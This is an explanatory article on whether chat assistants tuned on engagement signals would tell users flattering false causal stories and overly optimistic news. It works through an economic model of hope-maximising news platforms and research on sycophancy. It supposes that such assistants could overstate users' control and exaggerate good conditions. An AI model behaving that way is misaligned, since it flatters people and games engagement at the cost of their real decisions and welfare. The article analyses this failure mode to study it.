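# Would chat assistants tuned on engagement give users flattering false stories and optimistic answers?

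## What are anticipatory utility, narratives and engagement signals?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained first on large amounts of text and then trained further to give more useful answers. That further training can draw on users' reactions, such as whether they press a thumbs-up button, write another message or come back the next day. The economists Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) study a similar arrangement in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, which models a news outlet that holds its audience by keeping it hopeful. They find that such an outlet can do best by combining a false story about what causes success with news that is more optimistic than the facts justify. Whether assistants tuned on users' reactions drift the same way is an open question, and discussing it requires some terms from both fields.

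A woman with a salaried job wants to build a booking app for dog walkers in her city. Several firms are already working on similar apps. She asks an assistant whether to resign and build hers. This hypothetical case adapts an example from Eliaz and Spiegler, in which an aspiring entrepreneur hopes to be the first to succeed with a new product. Strong demand makes being first more valuable but also attracts competitors, so the entrepreneur is least likely to be first when it would be most profitable.

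### Information and narrative

A reply to the founder conveys two things that are easy to confuse: how good conditions are (do dog owners want this?) and what success depends on (her own effort, the market, or both).

In the model, conditions are called the "state", and a signal is a message about the state that a person receives before deciding what to do. The signal function specifies how often each message is sent in each state. Suppose an assistant always reports strong demand when demand is strong, and also reports it 30% of the time when demand is weak. Those two frequencies are its signal function, which has an optimistic bias because the assistant sometimes reports weak demand as strong but never the reverse.

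Eliaz and Spiegler use "narrative" to mean a claim about which factors cause an outcome, rather than a story with characters and a plot. They call a narrative false if it leaves out a real cause. With two candidate causes, there are four possible narratives, each based on a different statistic.

| Narrative | Claimed cause of success | Statistic offered as proof |
|---|---|---|
| True | Her action and the state of demand | Success rate among people who launched at this level of demand |
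| Empowering | Her action alone | Success rate among everyone who launched |
| Fatalistic | The state of demand alone | Success rate at this level of demand, among launchers and non-launchers together |
| Denial | Neither | Success rate among everyone, in all conditions |

None of the false narratives requires an invented figure. Suppose a hundred people launched such apps, each in a different city, fifty where demand was strong and fifty where it was weak. In the strong markets, which were crowded with rivals, ten of the fifty came first. In the weak markets thirty of the fifty did, though coming first there was worth less. Overall, 40% of the launches came first, and an assistant could accurately quote that figure to the founder. But it would be false to present 40% as the effect of launching in any market, because the true rate in a strong market is 20%.

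The people in the model know how often the news outlet reports bad conditions as good, and they discount its messages accordingly. Their only mistake is to treat a correlation in the records as the effect of an action.

### The payoff expected and the payoff received

Anticipatory utility is the payoff a person expects given her current beliefs, whether or not they are true. In the example, launching costs the founder 10, coming first in a strong market brings in 100, and coming first in a weak one brings in nothing. If she knows that demand is strong and believes the 40% chance of coming first, she expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Founders in her position will receive 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average. The 30 is her anticipatory utility, and she enjoys it the evening she reads the answer, a year or two before she receives the actual payoff. Eliaz and Spiegler treat anticipatory utility as a proxy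 for engagement, not as her welfare, because they assume that people return to sources that make them hopeful.

The idea that hope is itself a pleasure has a long history in economics. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, traces it to Jeremy Bentham and to William Stanley Jevons, who wrote of "anticipal pleasure" and "anticipal pain". Loewenstein also asked 30 undergraduates what they would pay for various experiences at various delays. On average, they would pay more for a film star's kiss in three days than for an immediate one, and much more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid an immediate one. They valued looking forward to the kiss and getting the shock over with. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, built such feelings into expected-utility theory, the standard account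 of choice under risk.

If hope is pleasant, a little self-deception may make people better off. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) worked out how much. Slight optimism brings a gain in proportion to its size, while the harm from worse choices is negligible at first because small mistakes near the best decision matter little. The harm catches up as optimism grows. People in their model understand how actions lead to payoffs and misjudge only the odds of good and bad conditions, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's news audience judges those odds correctly but misunderstands what its actions do.

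The reason for moving the error there comes from *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006), which considers a student choosing a thesis adviser. A lenient adviser praises every good thesis and some weak ones, which is an example of optimistic bias. A student who wants to feel hopeful would seem certain to prefer the lenient adviser to an honest one.

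But the student knows the adviser is lenient. Suppose half of all theses are good. An honest adviser praises only that half, so his praise proves that a thesis is good. An adviser who also passes half the weak theses gives praise three times in four, but his praise means only a two-in-three chance that the thesis is good. Three quarters of two thirds is one half, so praise is more frequent but less convincing, and the student's average belief doesn't change. Eliaz and Spiegler proved that no continuous utility function over beliefs can make a student consistently prefer a lenient adviser to an honest one and an honest one to a harsh one, if the student updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence). They concluded at the time that economists should probably give up Bayes' rule in such models. The 2026 model keeps the rule, and the false belief comes from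 the narrative instead.

*Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (January 2026), a study based on economic survey data, reports that the displeasure of expecting a loss outweighs the pleasure of expecting an equal gain. This fits a little awkwardly with the news model, where anticipatory utility is simply the expected payoff and has no such asymmetry. The founder might value an answer that eases her dread of failing more than one that raises her hopes of winning, so a provider seeking her return visits might learn to reassure her before it learned to raise her hopes.

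### How users' reactions reach the assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how a company tunes an assistant. The model first learns to imitate a set of good answers. Then it writes its own answers, each answer receives a rating, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely and answers like the poorly rated ones less likely.

People cannot rate every answer, so companies train a reward model, a second model (usually also a language model) that learns to predict human judgements. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping the human preferences while reducing the human labour. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between them predicts people's choices. In the usual formula,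 given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so equal scores mean even odds. If a cautious answer to the founder scores 1 and a cheering one scores 3, the formula predicts that people will choose the cheering one about 88% of the time. Finally, companies train the assistant to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

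The people who pick are often paid annotators with written guidelines. An engagement signal is instead a recorded behaviour of users that a company uses to train or select a model. (This is a different sense of "signal" from the one in the news model, where signals go from the source to its audience rather than from the audience back to the source.) *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists thumbs up and down, continuing the conversation, the mood of the user's next message and returning the next day.

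Such behaviour can enter at three points. Most directly, a company can train a reward model to predict the user's reaction rather than an annotator's choice, and add its score to the reward alongside those for helpfulness, safety and so on, as Han and colleagues did with heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Engagement can also decide which examples the assistant learns from. The assistant, or several versions of it, writes a few answers to the same message, a scoring model ranks them, and the best one goes into the training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) selected data this way, partly using predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes. Finally, a company can give two finished versions to randomly chosen groups of users and release the one that people use more. Doing this repeatedly pushes the assistant towards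 whatever is popular, even if the company keeps engagement out of training.

All of these measurements end long before the founder learns how her app has done. A thumbs-up comes within minutes, and a live test may last a week. Her reaction can therefore reflect the 30 she expects, but not the 10 she is likely to get. It may reflect neither, because people also continue conversations out of habit or because the answer was unclear. The link from hope to engagement is an assumption in the news model, and it needs separate evidence for assistants.

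A company can produce this result without anyone intending it. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that a news outlet may respond to past engagement data, possibly through a learning algorithm, and arrive at the profitable mixture of story and news without understanding why it works. Companies tune assistants in a roughly similar way.

### Four things that flattery can mean

The usual name for an assistant's habit of pleasing people is sycophancy: a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. Researchers divide it up in different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from nine facets, among them agreement, uncritical evaluation, obsequiousness and excitement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sorts cases by what the assistant aligns itself with, the means by which it does so and how serious the consequences are. In everyday speech most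 of this is just flattery, and in the founder's conversation flattery could take at least four forms:

- praise of the person ("you have a real gift for this")
- agreement with a belief she has voiced ("yes, dog owners are desperate for an app")
- validation of something she has already done ("resigning before you told your husband was understandable")
- a claim that she controls the outcome ("if you work hard enough, it will succeed")

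Only the claim about control is the empowering narrative. Agreement may overlap with the optimistic news, the other half of the prediction, but only if she voiced a hopeful belief about the market.

There is good evidence that at least some of these behaviours are separate inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found one set of internal activity patterns that accompanies agreeing with a false claim and another that accompanies praising the user. By adding or subtracting a pattern while the model was running, they could increase or decrease one behaviour and leave the other nearly unchanged. A company that stops its assistant from praising users excessively may therefore not have reduced its tendency to agree with false claims. We also can't assume that changing either behaviour would change what the assistant claims about control.

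*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability would justify. By that standard, it found excessive praise in 15.1% of answers from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates also varied widely by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 praising too much in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning and 0.3% of answers about chemistry. A conversation about whether to start a business is probably closer to moral reasoning because it has no answer key, though the study did not test business advice. The paper also separates praise of the person from praise of the process ("you thought this through carefully") and praise of the product. Praise of the process comes closest to the empowering narrative, but telling the founder that she has worked hard only judges her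 effort. It becomes a causal claim only when the assistant adds that her effort will decide the result.

Tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer contains an empowering narrative. "If this fails, you will have only yourself to blame" makes the same causal claim as "you can make this happen", but it is not flattering. After a failure, people are often comforted by the fatalistic narrative that nobody could have made it work in that market. A test that scores answers for warmth would therefore miss some empowering narratives and pick up many answers that contain none.

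### The question in testable form

A test could compare two assistants that differ only in whether their makers used engagement signals, either in training or in choosing which version to release. It would ask both assistants a set of questions like the founder's, where effort and conditions both affect the result, and vary the true conditions.

If the news model carries over, the engagement-tuned assistant will tell false narratives more often than its counterpart does, attributing success to the user's action alone. It will also give optimistic answers more often, reporting good conditions correctly but describing bad ones as good. Errors that are equally common in both directions would not count as optimism, and neither would a pessimistic bias.

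The more distinctive claim is that false narratives and rosy news occur together. In the founder's case, the model implies that neither a false narrative with fully accurate news nor a true narrative with rosy news raises her expectations any higher than the honest account does. So the two should appear in the same answers, and more tuning on engagement should bring more of both. If the assistant exaggerated demand for the app but was frank about the rivals and how they affect her chances, that would be a fault, quite possibly one produced by engagement signals, but it would be a more familiar kind of sycophancy that the news model would not explain.

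## Why does maximising hopeful expectations lead to a false story and optimistic news together?

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a false story and optimistic news raise people's hopes only in combination. Roughly, optimistic news leads some people to act when conditions are bad. In the main example, this means that success is easy but worth little. These easy successes raise the success rate among everyone who acted, and the false story leads the next reader to mistake that rate for her own chance of success when conditions are good. Eliaz and Spiegler posted the first version in March 2024, and *Theoretical Economics* has accepted a revised version, dated January 2026, with a more general main example.

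### What the platform chooses and what its users believe

The model has four variables. For the founder with the dog-walking app, the state t is the demand for such apps, the signal s is what the platform reports about demand, the action a is whether she launches, and the outcome y is whether she comes first. The platform picks in advance a signal function for its reports on demand and one of the four narratives (true, empowering, fatalistic or denial). It cannot influence the real chances of coming first.

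Founders then arrive one after another. Each reads the report, decides once whether to launch, and adds her result to a shared record that later founders learn from. A tiny share act at random, a technical device to ensure that the record contains some cases of every kind.

Before deciding, a founder needs to know how likely it is that demand is strong, given the report, and how likely she is to come first if she launches. She works out the first from Bayes' rule and her knowledge of how often the platform exaggerates, and she gets it right. She takes the second from the record, and here the narrative matters, because it determines whether she counts only launches made at the same level of demand (true) or all launches (empowering). Eliaz and Spiegler write her overall belief as a product:

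p(t | s) × p_N(y | t, a)

The first factor is the correct probability of the state given the signal. The second is the probability of the outcome as someone who believes narrative N would estimate it from the record.

Economists call this fitting a causal model to data. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) illustrates it with sixteen observations of three yes-or-no variables, X, Y and Z. X and Z each help to cause Y and have no effect on each other. Someone who wrongly assumes that X causes Y and Y causes Z will notice that Y is present in 75% of cases with X and 50% without, and that Z is present in 60% of cases with Y and 33% without. These percentages are all correct, but she will conclude from them that more X would bring more Z.

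The record also depends on what people do, so acting on a false belief can produce data that seem to support it. Ambuehl and colleagues retell Spiegler's example of a person who can take a supplement that hides a harmless symptom of a disease but does nothing about the disease. She thinks the symptom causes the disease. While she skips the supplement, she sees the symptom and the disease together, so hiding the symptom looks like a cure and she starts taking the supplement. Once she takes it every day, the symptom disappears whether or not she is ill, so the supplement looks useless and she cuts down. She ends up taking it some of the time. Economists call this a personal equilibrium, because her behaviour produces data that justify it when she interprets them through her causal story.

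The founders' record contains the same loop. The platform's reports influence who launches and in what conditions, and those launches make up the record. So a platform that changes its reports will eventually change the statistic it can quote to support its story.

The laboratory evidence in Ambuehl and colleagues' review is mixed on whether people form beliefs this way. Barron and Fries gave subjects other people's interpretations of ten data points, and these changed the subjects' predictions even though the subjects knew the interpreters had an incentive to mislead them. Kendall and Charles found that causal stories could shift people's choices, but all their stories ended with a recommendation, and the recommendation alone had a similar effect. Ambuehl and Huang tested personal equilibrium directly. Behaviour moved in the predicted directions, though much less than predicted, and many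 subjects thought causal effects were only a quarter as large as they were in the data. I trust the direction of the model's predictions more than their size.

The assumption that people are drawn to hope comes from *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020), where there is no platform and people adopt whichever narrative promises them most. According to work by Angrisani and colleagues that the review cites, that model fits how Americans' beliefs about Covid precautions changed. But when Ambuehl and Thysen had subjects choose between competing causal accounts, most chose the account with the better worst case. This finding is less of a problem for the news model, because a single platform picks the narrative for everyone, though that model still depends on hope to bring people back.

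### With a true story, accurate news is best

Suppose the platform has to tell the true story and can choose only its news. A founder who understands the causes and allows correctly for exaggeration will, on average, receive what she expects. The platform must therefore maximise her actual payoff to maximise her hopes, which it does by telling her everything it knows about demand. Extra information can't hurt her, because she can ignore it.

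Suppose, for example, that coming first is worth 1 to a founder in a strong market and nothing in a weak one. Launching costs 0.25, and a founder who launches in a strong market comes first half the time. If she thinks demand is strong with probability μ, launching is worth 0.5μ − 0.25 to her. This is positive only when μ is above 0.5. Below that, she stays in her job and gets zero. On a graph, her expected payoff is flat up to μ = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line.

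This curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards, so spreading her beliefs towards the extremes raises its average height. Accurate news spreads them as far as possible. Half the time she is certain that demand is weak and expects 0, and half the time she is certain that it is strong and expects 0.25, for an average of 0.125. With no news, she would stay at μ = 0.5 and expect 0.

Eliaz and Spiegler say the platform has no *strict* reason to bias its news, because sometimes the news makes no difference. If launching were free, the founder would launch no matter what she heard, and the platform could report anything about demand without changing her average hopes.

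This is compatible with Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, which shows that a prosecutor can increase the conviction rate, even before a fully rational judge, by choosing what evidence to gather and present. Bayes' rule fixes the average of the judge's beliefs, but the prosecutor can choose how they vary around it. The two cases differ in what the persuader wants. A firm that earned a fee for each launch could use the prosecutor's method on our founder, mixing some weak markets in with the strong ones so that she launched more often. A platform that wants her to be hopeful gains nothing from the extra launches, because she knows that some of them will be wasted and lowers her expectations accordingly.

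### The "American dream", step by step

Eliaz and Spiegler call their main example the American dream, because the platform tells people that success is entirely up to them while talking up the opportunities.

Demand is strong (t = 1) or weak (t = 0) with equal probability. A founder who doesn't launch can't come first, so y is 0. If she launches, the expected value of y is f₁ when demand is strong and f₀ when it is weak. Rivals crowd into strong markets, so f₀ is greater than f₁. Her payoff is ty − ca, where c is the cost of launching. We assume c is less than both f₁ and f₀ − f₁.

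The empowering narrative is only about y. A founder who believes it still knows that coming first in a weak market is worthless, but she wrongly thinks demand has no bearing on *whether* she comes first.

The same algebra covers Eliaz and Spiegler's example of a school student deciding how hard to work, where t is the extra pay that graduates earn and y is the prestige of the college he gets into. When degrees pay more, colleges become more selective. It also covers their 2024 version, in which an amateur investor actively manages his portfolio in the hope that it will rise, but share prices already reflect good economic conditions and so have less room to rise.

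Founders who are told the truth about everything launch only when demand is strong. Each of those launches is worth f₁ − c on average, which is positive because c is below f₁. Demand is strong half the time, so the honest benchmark is ½(f₁ − c).

The fatalistic and denial narratives are worse at producing hopeful expectations. A founder who believes either of them thinks that launching has no effect on her chances, so she won't pay to launch. If nobody launches, nobody comes first, and expectations fall to zero because the record contains no successes to be hopeful about.

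That leaves the empowering narrative. Let q₁ be the chance that the platform reports strong demand when demand is strong, and q₀ the chance that it does so when demand is weak. Suppose that founders launch whenever they hear a good report (this needs checking later). Then the success rate among everyone who launched is

r = (q₁f₁ + q₀f₀) / (q₁ + q₀)

A founder who hears a good report knows that demand is really strong with probability q₁/(q₁ + q₀). Believing that r is her chance of coming first at any level of demand, she multiplies the two and subtracts the cost. Good reports go out with probability ½(q₁ + q₀), so on average she expects

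½(q₁ + q₀) × [ r × q₁/(q₁ + q₀) − c ]

The platform always reports strong demand correctly, so any bias it has is optimistic. If it sent good reports more often in weak markets than in strong ones, it could raise expectations by swapping the two frequencies, so q₁ should be at least as large as q₀. The expression in square brackets depends only on the ratio of q₀ to q₁, because that ratio determines the mix of markets behind a good report. Raising both frequencies in proportion therefore sends the hopeful message more often without weakening it, and the platform should do so until q₁ reaches 1.

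With q₁ = 1, her average expectation simplifies to

½ [ (f₁ + q₀f₀)/(1 + q₀) − c(1 + q₀) ]

and subtracting the honest benchmark leaves the platform's gain:

½ [ (f₀ − f₁) × q₀/(1 + q₀) − c × q₀ ]

The first term is the extra hope that comes from the inflated success rate. The second is the cost of launching in weak markets, which the founder includes because she knows how often she will hear a good report and act on it. The cost grows in step with q₀, while the extra hope grows ever more slowly. A little more bias adds hope at the rate (f₀ − f₁)/(1 + q₀)² and cost at the rate c. At q₀ = 0 the comparison is between f₀ − f₁ and c, which is why the example needs c to be below f₀ − f₁: otherwise even the first false report would cost more hope than it brought. The platform should add bias until the two rates are equal, or until it is reporting strong demand every time:

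q₀ = min{ 1, √((f₀ − f₁)/c) − 1 }

Founders also act as the argument assumes. A bad report now proves that demand is weak, so no founder launches after one. After a good report, a founder launches because her expected payoff from doing so is positive. This follows because her average expectation is above the honest benchmark, which is itself positive.

### The example in numbers

If f₀ = 1, f₁ = 0.5 and c = 0.25, everyone who launches in a weak market comes first, as do half of those who launch in a strong one. The formula then gives q₀ = √2 − 1, so the platform reports about 41% of weak markets as strong.

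In a hypothetical group of 2,000 founders, half are in strong markets and half in weak ones. All 1,000 in strong markets hear good news, as do 414 of those in weak markets, and these 1,414 founders launch. In the strong markets, 500 come first. In the weak markets all 414 do, but coming first there earns them nothing. The platform can still truthfully say that 914 of the 1,414 founders who launched, or 64.6%, came first.

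Of the 1,414 founders who hear good news, 1,000 are in strong markets, so a founder who hears it puts her chance of strong demand at 70.7%. She puts her chance of coming first at 64.6%. Multiplying the two gives her a 45.7% chance of a win that pays, for an expected payoff of 0.207 after the cost of launching. Including the founders who hear bad news and don't launch, the average expected payoff is 0.146.

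Only 500 of the 1,414 launchers (35.4%) actually get a win that pays. The average payoff after costs is 0.104 per launcher, or 0.073 across all 2,000 founders. If the platform had been honest, founders would have expected an average of 0.125 and received it. The platform has raised their expectations by about 17% and cut their actual payoffs by about 41%.

The next table, calculated for this reference from the published formulas, shows what happens at other levels of bias when the platform tells the empowering story.

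| Share of weak markets reported as strong | Chance of strong demand after good news | Success rate among launchers | Payoff expected | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 0.142 | 0.100 |
| 41.4% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| 70% | 58.8% | 70.6% | 0.140 | 0.038 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 0.125 | 0.000 |

The payoff users receive falls steadily as bias increases, while the payoff they expect rises and then falls back. With these numbers, a platform that always reported strong demand would give users no more hope than an honest one would, and their average payoff would be zero. Reporting just a fifth of weak markets as strong produces about three quarters of the largest possible gain in hope.

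The platform biases its reports more when launching costs less, because wasted launches then lower a founder's expectations less. If launching cost 0.4, the platform would report only about 12% of weak markets as strong. At any cost of 0.125 or less, it would report strong demand every time.

The founder's original figures turn out to be a case of this kind. There launching cost 10, the prize was 100, and launchers came first 20% of the time in strong markets and 60% in weak ones. In units of the prize, c is 0.1 and f₀ − f₁ is 0.4, so the formula gives q₀ = 1. Everyone launches, half of them in weak markets, and 40% come first. The founder knows that the report tells her nothing, so she puts strong demand at even odds and expects 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 10. On average founders receive 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 0. With a true story and accurate news they would have expected 5 and received 5. (These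 figures too are this reference's own calculation.)

### Why neither half works alone

The table separates the story from the news, using f₀ = 1, f₁ = 0.5 and c = 0.25 as before. It gives the average payoff that founders expect under each combination, which is again this reference's own calculation. Rosy news means that the platform reports 41.4% of weak markets as strong.

| | Accurate news | Rosy news |
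|---|---|---|
| True story | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| False (empowering) story | 0.125 | 0.146 |

When the news is accurate, the false story makes no difference. Founders launch only in strong markets, so the overall success rate in the record of launches is the same as the success rate in strong markets, 50%. A founder who ignores demand when she reads the record still gets the right answer.

With rosy news and a true story, the founder looks only at launches in strong markets and sees that half of them came first. She also knows that a good report means a 70.7% chance of strong demand. She still launches, because a 35.4% chance of a paying win is worth more than the 0.25 cost, but she expects, and gets, only 0.073 on average.

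Founders actually receive the same payoff under both stories, 0.125 with accurate news and 0.073 with rosy news, because the false story doesn't change any decisions at these values. The harm to founders comes entirely from the news, and the false story turns what would have been a loss of hope into a gain.

Eliaz and Spiegler explain the gain by correlation neglect, which means treating two related quantities as if they were unrelated. Among the 1,414 launchers, 70.7% had strong demand and 64.6% came first. The founder treats these as unrelated, so she estimates a 45.7% chance of both. Only 35.4% of launchers had both, because those in weak markets were more likely to come first. She therefore overestimates her chance of a paying win, which requires both, by about ten percentage points.

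If a share μ of launchers are in strong markets, the founder overestimates by μ(1 − μ)(f₀ − f₁), the negative of the covariance between demand and coming first. When the news is accurate, μ is 1 and the error is zero, because all launchers face the same demand and there is no correlation to neglect. Rosy news adds launches in weak markets to the record, which creates the correlation. A founder with the empowering story overlooks this correlation, which a founder with the true story would take into account.

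She would have trouble finding the mistake by checking her beliefs one at a time. She correctly believes that demand is strong half the time and that 45.7% of all founders, including those who never launch, will come first (914 out of 2,000 do). She is wrong only about how often strong demand and coming first occur together. She expects 646 paying wins among the 2,000 founders, but there are 500.

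This is an instance of a more general result from Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, which considers people who fit a causal diagram to data and use it to forecast single variables. Spiegler proved that their forecasts are right on average, whatever the true process, if and only if the diagram directly links any two variables that it treats as direct causes of a third. The founder's diagram meets this condition because it is a chain from demand to the report to the launch to coming first, so no variable in it has two direct causes. But her payoff depends jointly on demand and coming first, and the result doesn't guarantee that her forecasts of the two together are right on average.

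In the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), many people counted the same information twice when it reached them through several related news sources. Subjects differed widely in how far they did this, and the complexity of the problem mattered a great deal. Overlooking the link between strong demand and stiff competition is a different mistake, and perhaps a harder one to make when the competition is visible. A founder who can see five rival apps in the app store may realise without being told that a popular market is crowded.

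The founder already allows for the platform's false good news, so a warning that it exaggerates would tell her nothing new, and she would still expect 0.146. Real users may not discount what they hear in this way. Seeing the success rate for strong markets alone would help her. Her expectation would then fall to 0.073, below the 0.125 she would have under honest reporting, and a platform that wanted her hopeful would do best to make its news accurate again.

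## For which preferences and circumstances does the result hold?

The American dream example has only two levels of demand and one decision. Eliaz and Spiegler also prove three general results (Propositions 1 to 3) that show how much of it carries over to other settings. The empowering story carries over widely, and the optimistic news less so. Neither has any advantage over honesty when good circumstances make success both more likely and more valuable.

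All three results require action-separable preferences, meaning that the payoff has the form v(t, y) − C(a), where v is the value of outcome y in state t and C is the cost of action a. The founder's payoff, ty − ca, has this form. It would not if resigning cost her more in a strong market, for instance because developers' salaries also rise in such a market.

### Why the story is about control

By Proposition 1, if any mixture of story and news can beat the honest benchmark, the empowering narrative is part of an optimal mixture. The proof rules out the other narratives. The true story can't beat the benchmark, for the reasons given earlier, so only the fatalistic and denial narratives remain to be ruled out.

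As in the founder's case, someone who believes the fatalistic narrative always takes the cheapest action. She learns correctly from the record how often each outcome occurs in each state when people behave as she does, so she expects what she will receive on average, even if she is wrong about what other actions would achieve. She can't earn more this way than by choosing the best action each time with full information.

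The denial narrative is harder to rule out. Its believers also take the cheapest action, but they treat the outcome as unrelated to the state, which can make them too hopeful. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the empowering narrative can always make people at least as hopeful if the platform pairs it with uninformative news. People then behave the same way in every state, so the success rate for each action is an average over all states. Believers in denial rely on that average for the cheapest action. Believers in the empowering narrative therefore expect at least as much, and perhaps more if a costlier action looks worth taking.

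The proposition allows ties between narratives. It also doesn't establish that a platform can beat the benchmark in any particular case.

### When false hope has a price

Proposition 2 concerns what Eliaz and Spiegler call regular environments. In these, a fully informed person who knows the true causes has exactly one best action in each state, and that action differs from state to state. The founder's case is regular, because she should launch when demand is strong and stay in her job when demand is weak. In a regular environment, a platform that beats the honest benchmark must change what people do.

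To see why, suppose people behaved exactly as they would under honest reporting. Each action would then occur in only one state, so a believer in the empowering narrative would read the record correctly, as founders do when the news is accurate, and expect no more than the benchmark. The denial narrative couldn't help either, because its believers take the easiest action in every state, whereas people under honest reporting change their action with the state.

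So people's behaviour must change, and any change makes them worse off because the honest action was the single best one in each state. In a regular environment, a platform that raises hopes above the benchmark therefore always lowers people's real payoffs.

In other cases, false hope may do no harm. Eliaz and Spiegler give a numerical example in which the action has no effect and the good outcome occurs only when it is worthless. To illustrate, one could imagine a woman asking an assistant about her chances after a final job interview. Half of the jobs she might be in line for are good, but people like her always get the bad ones and never the good ones. She can send a follow-up letter, but it won't help. Half of such applicants get the job, and if she assumes this rate is the same for good and bad jobs, she puts her chance of landing a good one at a quarter, when it is zero. If a good job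 is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0, she expects 0.25 and receives nothing. She would also have received nothing had she known the truth, and her hope doesn't lead her to a worse decision, so the denial narrative does as well as the empowering one.

Regularity is a strict condition. If demand has three levels and the founder still has only two options, the same option must be best for at least two of the levels, so the environment can't be regular.

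This matters for the claim that the story and the news work only together, as an example calculated for this reference shows. Suppose demand is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong, and coming first is worth 0, 1 or 2. Launching costs 0.25. Launchers come first 80% of the time in middling markets and 40% of the time in strong ones. With perfectly accurate news, founders launch in both, and 60% of them come first. A founder who believes the empowering story applies the 60% to both kinds of market. Her average expected payoff is 0.433, compared with 0.367 if she believed the true story. She makes the same decisions under either story, so her actual average payoff is 0.367.

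In this case, the false story raises hopes even when the news is accurate, though rosy news might raise them further. Accurate news prevented this in the original example only because all launches then took place in the same conditions. Real market conditions vary by degree and people usually have only a few options, so a tuned assistant could gain from overstating users' control even while describing conditions accurately.

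### The optimistic news is not a general theorem

Eliaz and Spiegler derive the optimistic bias for the American dream but don't prove that it is optimal in general. In footnote 10, they say that even in regular environments they can't rule out an optimal strategy that pairs the empowering narrative with full information.

This can happen when people are indifferent between two actions and sometimes choose one, sometimes the other. They then take the same action in several states even though everyone knows the state, so the record mixes those states together much as it does when the news is biased. Proposition 2 establishes only that behaviour must change, and inconsistent choices are one such change.

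In a second example with an optimistic bias, people want the outcome to match the state. Eliaz and Spiegler leave it abstract, but the person could be a baker who wants a crowd on days when her shelves are full and a quiet shop when they are half empty. Her shelves tend to be half empty before holidays, when customers come anyway. Full and half-empty days are equally common, and advertising is free. If she advertises, a crowd comes on 60% of full-shelf days and 90% of half-empty days. If she doesn't, a crowd comes on 60% of half-empty days and fewer than 60% of full-shelf days.

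If an honest source told her in advance how full her shelves would be, she would advertise only on full-shelf days, and the crowd would match her shelves half the time. If the source instead reported a tenth of half-empty days as full and told her that crowds depend only on advertising, she would expect a match 51.2% of the time and get one 48.5% of the time, by this reference's calculation. Eliaz and Spiegler show that a small optimistic bias beats honesty here, but they don't work out the best strategy.

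The evidence for optimistic news is one full derivation and one example in which a little optimism helps. If engagement-tuned assistants overstated users' control without giving optimistic news, that would be evidence against the American dream as a description of them, but not against Proposition 1.

### When honesty produces the most hope

In both examples, the outcome that people want in good circumstances is more likely in bad ones. Proposition 3 shows that this pattern follows from two conditions, which are easiest to describe when states and outcomes are both ordered from worse to better.

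The first condition is that v is supermodular, meaning that moving to a better outcome adds at least as much value in a better state as in a worse one. The founder meets this condition because coming first is worth more when demand is strong. The second condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. Whatever action a person takes, a better state must not reduce the odds of a better outcome relative to a worse one. The founder fails this condition because strong demand attracts rivals. When both conditions hold, the true story with complete information is optimal.

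By Proposition 1, only the empowering narrative needs checking. Its believers treat the state and the outcome as unrelated among people who took the same action. If good states and good outcomes tend to occur together, and are worth most together, ignoring the connection makes believers too pessimistic. They expect no more than their behaviour will actually earn them, which is at most what fully informed people earn.

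We can see this by reversing the founder's chances. Suppose launchers always come first in strong markets and half the time in weak ones, and the cost is still 0.25. Under honest reporting, founders would expect and receive 0.375. If the platform told the empowering story and reported 41.4% of weak markets as strong, they would expect only 0.25 but receive 0.323. (These figures are this reference's own calculation.) The empowering story now lowers their expectations because it leads them to apply to strong markets a success rate that weak markets have pulled down.

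These conditions are sufficient for honesty but not necessary. The founder's original case fails the second condition, but honesty is still best there if launching costs more than f₀ − f₁.

### Preferences of other kinds

In the 2024 version, Eliaz and Spiegler also studied preferences in which the state or the outcome, rather than the action, contributes separately to the payoff. They kept these results in the June 2025 version but left them out of the 2026 version.

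When preferences are separable in the state, the payoff is v(a, y) + w(t). People care about how well their action a fits the outcome y, and the state t matters to them only through the second term, which neither the story nor the news can change on average. If any strategy does better than honesty in this case, the fatalistic narrative is part of an optimal strategy. The empowering narrative can't help, because people who believe it correctly estimate how often each outcome follows each action, which is all they need to know.

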